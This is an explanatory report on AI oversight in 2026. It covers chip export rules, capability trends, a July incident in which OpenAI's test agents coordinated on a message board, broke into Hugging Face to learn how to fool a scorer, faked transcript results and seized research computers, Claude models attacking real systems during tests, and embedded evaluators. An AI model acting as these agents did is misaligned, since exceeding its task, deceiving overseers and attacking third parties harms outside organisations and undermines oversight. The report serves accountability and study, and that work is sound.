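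A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tries to close this route. The department's export agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, wants to stop companies using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips to China (BIS (2026)). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main parts:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries.
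- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Data centers that share work count together.
- Data centers that already supply this much have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for users based in the United States.

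The threshold is low. An Nvidia H100 scores just under 16,000 on this measure, so about 760 of them reach it, while each leading lab uses the equivalent of more than a million. The rule also mostly avoids the argument over whether using a model remotely is an export, because the licence applies to the chips, which have to be shipped.

Moonshot normally puts out a major release about every six months. People familiar with the matter say it expects that gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These are anonymous forecasts about the effects of a rule that had been in force for a week, and the department may still grant licences.

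The rule could extend the lead by more than it delays any one model. Suppose each Moonshot release arrives five months behind the frontier. Just before the next release, its newest model would be 11 months behind if it releases every six months, and 17 months behind if it releases every year. Other open-weight developers would release models during some of that time, and a well-funded one outside China would not face the same limits. The rule cannot affect K3.1 Pro, which people have already downloaded.

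### What a few months are worth

METR's main measure of progress, the time horizon, gives a rough idea of how much AI models can improve during a delay. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with the best public models reaching up to 27 hours. From 2019 to 2025, they had doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026).

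If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. The table applies this to three delays that matter for oversight.

| Delay | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | A 27-hour horizon becomes | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-day government review | 1.2-fold | 33 hours | 1.1-fold |
| A six-month lead | 3.2-fold | 86 hours | 1.8-fold |
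| Two years of lawmaking | About 100-fold | About 2,700 hours | 11-fold |

A model is still close to the best when a 30-day review of it ends. But if a legislature took two years to act, starting when the best models could do about three days' work, newer models would be able to do well over a year's work by the time it finished. This assumes the trend lasts that long, and nobody knows whether it will.

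The six-month row shows that a developer can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in what their models can do widens. At the old rate, a model six months behind could handle tasks a little over half as long as the leading model could, but at the new rate it can handle tasks less than a third as long.

A leading lab's advantage might start to grow if its best models speed up research and no one else can use them. METR's study of Anthropic found that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI systems could be improving themselves with little human help within a year. Measurements of open-weight models do not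 yet clearly show the leader's advantage growing.

### What task length leaves out

A time horizon describes tasks a model completes half the time, and most employers would want a higher success rate. The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can automatically reward correct answers during training. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes more judgment, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

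The horizons are also less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task (ErnestScribbler, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but an error as large as the differences between individual testers could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

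*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the forecast time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data showed and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, which is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as three days of an employee's job, though the companies' figures also depend on which tasks their staff choose to give to AI.

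For an overseer, the biggest limitation of task length is that it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A small improvement can be enough to complete an attack that used to fail, as AISI found when it retested Mythos Preview in May, so even a 1.2-fold increase in task length can matter. A harmless model may also be able to complete very long tasks. Task length is useful for judging how quickly a test result goes out of date, but much less useful for deciding which models to stop.

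### The case for acting inside the lab

These numbers suggest that oversight has to happen before a model leaves its developer. Two governments tested K3 and published their findings within a week. A former US official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, just as quickly, but that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Faster publication still gave the agencies no say over K3, and Moonshot released the weights anyway.

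Acting earlier could delay distillation and reduce the risk of theft, but it would not stop rivals from making progress independently. Rivals need access to a model's answers to distil it, so delaying its release would hold them back too. An overseer inside the lab could also insist on better protection against theft.

US oversight also has limited reach, because American officials can enter an American lab but have no comparable access to Moonshot's. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the voluntary US review scheme does not yet cover open-weight models. Oversight inside the leading labs can therefore influence when a dangerous capability first appears and how well its developer guards it, but it can't control whether the capability eventually spreads unless other countries adopt similar oversight.

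### Using the lead to prepare

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay that governments should stop relying on non-proliferation to prevent AI misuse. As a capability gets cheaper to build, more people can build it, and blocking access means controlling more and more of them. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and would use it to build defences. AISI similarly describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare while only closed models have the most dangerous abilities.

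Fixing software has a big advantage over trying to contain a model, because it still helps if the overseer's forecast of the spread is wrong by a few months. It also doesn't require Moonshot's cooperation. A hospital that has fixed its software is safer from every model, including those its government doesn't know about.

But defence takes time too. Project Glasswing's partners found flaws faster than software owners could fix them, and publishing a fix can help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. In cases like these, defenders have only the few days or weeks before users install an update.

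Open-weight models can also help defenders. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, says the platform used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during an attack, and that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same Next Web article, calls this overstated because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Papadatos's argument is probably stronger for hospitals, and Delangue's for technology companies with engineers on call.

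The length of buffer needed also depends on the danger. Software owners can distribute a fix to millions of machines, while a defence against a new biological weapon might require factories, stockpiles and years of trials. Seven months would be a short buffer against a software threat and almost useless against a biological one, unless preparation had started long before the capability appeared.

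### If adoption is slow

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are less worried about timing. In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects depend more on the pace at which people and organisations change, which is much slower. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. On this view, ordinary institutions have time to respond, provided governments reform them.

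METR's results on judgment and the companies' internal data fit this argument fairly well. It is probably right for employment, schools and medical practice, where a law that takes two years could still arrive before most of the change it is meant to regulate. The argument is weaker where users have already reorganised their work around AI. Demand for K3 filled Moonshot's computing capacity in three days, presumably because many customers could switch to a new model with little effort. Criminals who already use AI can switch just as easily.

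Slow adoption also delays defenders. Organisations that take years to use AI in their daily work often take months to install a security update. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan seem to recognise this, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They and Toner would therefore spend money on many of the same things. They disagree more about urgency, which depends on whether the worst harms need wide adoption or just one capable attacker.

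### The objection about concentrated power

Any measure that lengthens the lead also lengthens the time in which a few companies hold abilities nobody else has. An overseer that restricts everyone else may end up protecting those companies' position. In 1946, the Soviet Union made a similar complaint about American control of atomic energy.

AISI worries about open-weight models but also lists their benefits. Users can run them privately, adapt them to particular jobs and rely on them not to change, and researchers can study how they work inside. The shutdown of Fable 5 in June also gave foreign governments a practical reason to want models that neither Anthropic nor the US government can switch off.

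The people arguing about this often have money at stake. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, warned after K3's launch that a world dominated by open weights could end in "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, and Moonshot gains customers when its weights spread. Blocking distillation protects the American labs' revenue as well as national security. Their arguments may still be right, but these financial interests are a reason to have someone without a stake judge them.

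After K3's release, American commentators and companies debated a ban on Chinese open-weight models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). A ban could reduce American businesses' reliance on software that may contain hidden faults. But it would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals could still download copies abroad, and it would leave law-abiding Americans with fewer alternatives to the leading labs.

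The objection is strongest against broad restrictions that have no end date and no outside check on the companies they protect. A government could partly answer it by limiting only specific dangerous abilities and by demanding more from the labs in return for any help in keeping their lead. Limiting specific abilities is hard with open-weight models because, as CAISI points out, people who run a model themselves can get around its safeguards. A developer that wants to share everything except the hacking ability therefore has to find a way to leave that ability out of the model.

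## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026: harm before any release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack, so nobody would have scheduled a pre-release test of it.

### From a message board to a break-in

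The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems that OpenAI uses to measure what its models could do without safeguards. OpenAI had therefore run them without many of the protections that its public products have. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline, but they all installed software from a shared server, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other there. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

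| Date | What the agents did | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving messages during training, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared server | An alert led staff to the message board, but they let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
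| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board, got online again and found Hugging Face login credentials | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intruders and shut them out |
| 19 July | Reached OpenAI's own research computers | An alert set off OpenAI's investigation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board by 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research prototype, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. In their written reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was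 outside their assignment, but they joined because they thought it would help the group.

The agents copied private code and some private data, and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems. Six days after Hugging Face shut them out, agents running on another unreleased model found keys that the first agents had left on OpenAI's shared server. They used the keys to take control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

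### Nine days to find the source

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its monitoring picked up using AI to sort security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company reported the attack to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

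OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned the attack on its own computers. While investigating that attack, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, and the two companies matched their evidence. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted the break-in the next day and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That account gives the company more credit than its later timeline supports. Hugging Face had already found an OpenAI server's name in its evidence, so it might have traced the attack without help.

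OpenAI kept its executives and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee informed. It also notified the maker of the server software and the owners of other online accounts the agents had used. AI executives were demanding details by 24 July, when OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published the report almost five weeks later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report left out the exact instructions OpenAI had given the agents. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

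The warnings OpenAI missed earlier are more troubling than the nine days. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders traced an alert to the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the server. They repaired it, but the leaders of incident response did not understand how important the messages were, and testing resumed two days later. The Foundation's committee could hardly have acted on a warning that those leaders had not understood.

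### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research prototype and related models, encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it. It removed the shared server from the environment where the agents had worked, restricted other routes to the internet and began running high-risk code in more isolated virtual machines. It also expanded chain-of-thought monitoring to cover the training and testing of frontier models. In this kind of monitoring, software scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

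The most useful change may be a new default of pausing work when an alert can't be ruled out quickly. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the work if they cannot conclusively dismiss the alert within another 30 minutes. Under that rule, the staff who found the message board on 27 June would probably have had to stop the test.

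OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI built this monitoring after studying the incident, and the next group of agents may write less openly about what they are doing.

### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behavior. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, though the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

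The team worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. The work was originally planned for two days, and the team had only about 285 transcripts at first. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much fuller set after they pointed out the gaps.

Wijk and colleagues' main finding contradicted OpenAI's first account, in which the agents had broken in to steal the test's answers. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce an answer to any of the problems within hours of setting up the board. But the agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI had never set up such a check. OpenAI's report, published the same day, still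 described the agents as trying to steal solutions.

Agents that study their examiner and tamper with the record could spoil any test, not just one whose answers they can steal. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results the agents had faked. The fakes the team found were small trials, and the agents wrote about deceiving the scorer, not people. The faking still matters because investigators depend on such transcripts.

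Wijk and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their work. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own computers. The seven agreed questions did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its response, how the behaviour had developed in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The team could not run experiments on the research prototype because OpenAI had locked it away.

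The team of three also had far too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the team did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The team could not rule out that some of the analysis agents had lied.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the evidence with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it turned to GLM-5.2. Wijk and colleagues ran into similar filters until OpenAI switched them off. An investigator may therefore need a developer's help to use AI tools as well as to get records.

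### Anthropic searches its own records

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, beginning in April. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed the break-in.

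These agents were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, not because they had escaped. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued. Mythos 5 considered that the targets might be real, convinced itself they were not, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic sees this as grounds for cautious optimism, but three unplanned incidents are weak evidence of a trend.

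Anthropic then signed an agreement with METR for an eight-week independent investigation, with an option to extend. Its terms are broader than OpenAI's. Anthropic says that METR can see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and that employees are allowed to share confidential information with METR.

In August, while compiling material for METR, Anthropic had already found a batch of transcripts that its first review had missed. The batch included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*). Anthropic had searched in good faith and published what it found, but it discovered the gap only because an outsider had asked for records.

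The UK's AI Security Institute also reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that two of its outside testing partners had found its models going beyond the limits of their tests. It no longer looks rare for models to reach real systems during tests, although OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. The attack's scale was certainly unusual.

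### Would testing before release have caught it?

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, thinks outsiders test models too late. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote after the break-in, in a post quoted by Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He argued that a capable model with bad aims will already do damage during training or internal tests. The podcast host Wiblin describes a METR study motivated by a similar concern, which examined what new models could get away with inside the companies that built them, before any outsider knows they exist.

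The timing of the attack supports Hobbhahn. On 26 June, OpenAI opened its preview of GPT-5.6 to government-approved customers. The same day, agents in an internal test took over the shared server, and at least one of them was running on the research prototype. The government was focused on the product. Its voluntary scheme schedules early access by counting back from a model's release date, and OpenAI was never going to release this prototype.

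An outside tester would also have struggled to reproduce the conditions. The attack involved hundreds of agents running for very long periods on shared equipment, and some of the problems may have been impossible to solve. Testers told Axios that they sometimes get only days with a new model, through a single usage-capped connection shared with other testers. The developers' own tests also have gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had exposed failures its pre-deployment tests had missed.

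Pre-release testing is meant to find out what members of the public could do with a product, so it would be unfair to call a test of Fable 5's safeguards a failure because it did not prevent a break-in by an unreleased OpenAI model. Product safeguards also seem to work against this kind of behaviour. When OpenAI repeated the hacking problems with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

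That result is reassuring for customers, but it also suggests that testing the finished product would have given little warning of what the same model might do in the lab. The reply therefore supports keeping pre-release testing, but not relying on it alone.

The two risks are also connected, because ExploitGym is partly a test for misuse. A developer removes a model's safeguards and tells it to attack something to learn what a criminal might do with it. A government that demands more thorough tests before release will lead to more of these experiments, so it also needs to know how securely developers and outside testers run them.

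It is less certain that an outsider watching the training would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's later review found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the prototype's training runs, so there was evidence to notice. Apollo Research argues that independent assessors could examine such runs, keep the developer's secrets and publish only their conclusions. It concedes that developers know their own training far better, but expects assessors who work with several companies to become better at detecting scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of its own aims. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from more of it. OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue, so an outsider would also have needed someone obliged to heed their warnings.

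### The investigator who arrives afterwards

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Who chose it? | OpenAI |
| What can it see? | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied, and staff who agreed to talk |
| When? | From 29 July, 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended |
| What can it publish? | Its findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
| What can it stop? | Nothing |

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It used this power to protect trade secrets, for example by limiting direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their freedom to say this publicly makes the redactions easier to trust.

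They also admitted that, while drafting, they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their judgment calls. They stand by their conclusions. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, described the same problem in pre-release testing to Axios. Because companies give access voluntarily, he said, "you have to stay on their good side". An investigator with a legal right of entry or permanent access would have less reason to worry about the next invitation. Both companies began to offer evaluators permanent access that autumn.

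Investigating an incident afterwards can still help prevent the next one. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. A log would have helped at OpenAI, where different teams saw parts of the problem in May, June and early July. But if the company had decided which cases were serious, outside researchers might never have heard about the 27 June alert, which on-call staff did not consider serious enough to stop a test.

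## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

METR was already studying the labs' internal models before the Hugging Face break-in. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, it assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using in their own work. It published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, members of an outside organisation who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. These evaluators can see much more than earlier testers could, but they cannot stop anything. Both companies also kept a redaction right, the power to remove information from what the evaluators publish.

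### The pilot at four companies

Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw written reasoning. Each also told METR in confidence what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI agents, and how fast the company was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public report after the companies had approved which of their non-public facts it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to run periodically, regardless of release schedules, so it could cover models that never go through pre-release testing.

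METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own and nobody at the company has approved it or knows about it. It asked whether the companies' agents were able to start one, whether they might try, and whether they would get the chance. For a small rogue deployment, METR concluded that the answer in early 2026 was plausibly yes to all three, but that the agents could not have made one that would survive serious efforts to shut it down.

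METR expected the agents to become harder to stop within months. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated on an attack that nobody at the company knew about. The attack makes METR's warning look reasonable, although it was not quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the agents.

METR described the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. Earlier agreements had required it to submit certain reports for a company's approval. This time no company could block the industry-wide report, but each had other protections:

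- It could withdraw silently at any point before approving the release of its non-public information.
- It could redact or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- It saw a draft a week before publication. METR made minor edits in response to comments but did not ask for approval.

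The option to leave silently is the worst of these for readers, who can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. It also let a company see how the assessment was going before deciding whether to stay. But without that option, METR might have had fewer participants, or none, and it was trying to show that such a report was possible.

METR's need for good relationships affected smaller decisions too. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A regulator or a large customer would probably find those comparisons more useful than anything else in the report. METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

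### Employee-like access, and something less

In September Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the access had begun. Six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic also works on more limited terms with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

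OpenAI's programme came a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own assignment:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks.
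- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is analysing them mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The evaluators have published many of the terms themselves. The most detailed account is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

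| Term | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's September promise | Four months for Apollo Research; six weeks from early December for Transluce |
| Access | Most of what Anthropic's own risk team can use | Materials agreed for each assignment; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Funding | METR takes no payment; Anthropic supplies equipment, workspace and AI usage | METR and Transluce take no payment; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
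| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially | Disclosure of conflicts and cool-off periods; OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove non-public information |
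| Disputes | METR can reveal that Anthropic made redactions and whether they mattered | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

The access terms matter most. METR's staff at Anthropic can follow a lead from one internal system to another, while an assessor at OpenAI must ask for anything outside the agreed scope. An assessor studying only the largest training run could miss problems in a smaller one. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI some reason to agree to its requests.

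Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will examine at least one of them. This restriction looks odd after the Hugging Face attack, in which most of the agents ran on such a model. If Transluce found a similar problem in December, it could tell OpenAI and the Foundation's committee but not the public.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its September principles for outside assessors, asks for time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw, since attackers could use the details before the company has repaired it, but it is harder to justify for a finding that one of OpenAI's safety tests doesn't measure what the company thinks it does.

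Even without a delay, the findings will quickly become outdated. If METR's estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time holds, then by the end of Apollo Research's four months of work, the best models will handle tasks about twice as long as those they could handle at the start. Apollo Research plans two reports, one on what training encourages and one on tests, internal use and whether suspicious reasoning is detectable. Splitting the work should help a little if the report on training comes out first.

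In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the partners are credible, but argues that it plainly falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that the companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work than assessment. That seems right, since the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It doesn't make OpenAI more accountable, though it may make the company's models safer.

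### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

On 5 November METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating AI research at Anthropic. A lab that speeds up this way could outpace anyone trying to check its work, as well as its rivals.

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the question from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They did most of this work before Anthropic announced the embedded programme.

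The central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got only 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

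METR's headline estimate, which applies only to well-specified tasks, was about twice the earlier rate. Its staff guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although they thought other factors had influenced the speed-up in late 2025. 80% of a 0.9 increase in the rate of progress is about 0.7, so by this rough calculation AI alone would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with the top of the confidence interval gives 2.4.

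Those two answers fall on either side of a figure Anthropic had already published. Its August Risk Report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR had also read, gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that a factor above 2 was plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

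Anthropic's public wording sounded more reassuring than its private analysis, though it was not false. Only someone who had read both could have pointed this out, and METR did so publicly while Anthropic had a right to redact. This is about the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators can tell the public something it would not otherwise learn.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement matters even though both sides thought the immediate risk was small, because such a threshold is meant to make a developer prepare before the danger arrives.

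### The missing evidence

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk freely, but kept it from publishing most of the evidence METR had found most useful, to avoid helping Anthropic's competitors. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

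Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently. Readers can therefore check only part of METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement for the rest.

Liam Byrne, chair of a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report (White, 2026). Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but accepted that its redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

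Anthropic's worry about competitors is real, but it doesn't explain very well why no public body should see the evidence in confidence. Drug companies routinely show regulators trade secrets. A parliamentary committee might leak, but a security agency with trained staff and secure offices would be a reasonable alternative.

OpenAI's deal with Transluce partly addresses this by giving the complete findings to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Unlike a parliamentary committee, it can halt a release. But it belongs to the same organisation that OpenAI's directors come from, so nobody outside the company's structure will see the full evidence.

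### Who may talk to the evaluators

An evaluator who reads a company's documents sees only what the company chose to write down. Talking to employees can also reveal documents that nobody had mentioned. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". As Von Arx reads OpenAI's terms, only two of the four assessors could really talk to staff, and none could read Slack, the messaging service where employees discuss their work.

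Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

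Requiring confirmation has some merit, because an employee can be wrong or repeat a rumour. But it reveals to OpenAI what its staff have been telling the assessors, and with a team of six inside the company it may not be hard to guess who said it. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list, and that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen the relationships over time.

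OpenAI's employees also had a recent reason to be careful. In October, five weeks before the programme began, the company dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

The company said its own investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what the researchers had shared.

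Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for firing him, and that "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working across companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep its AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

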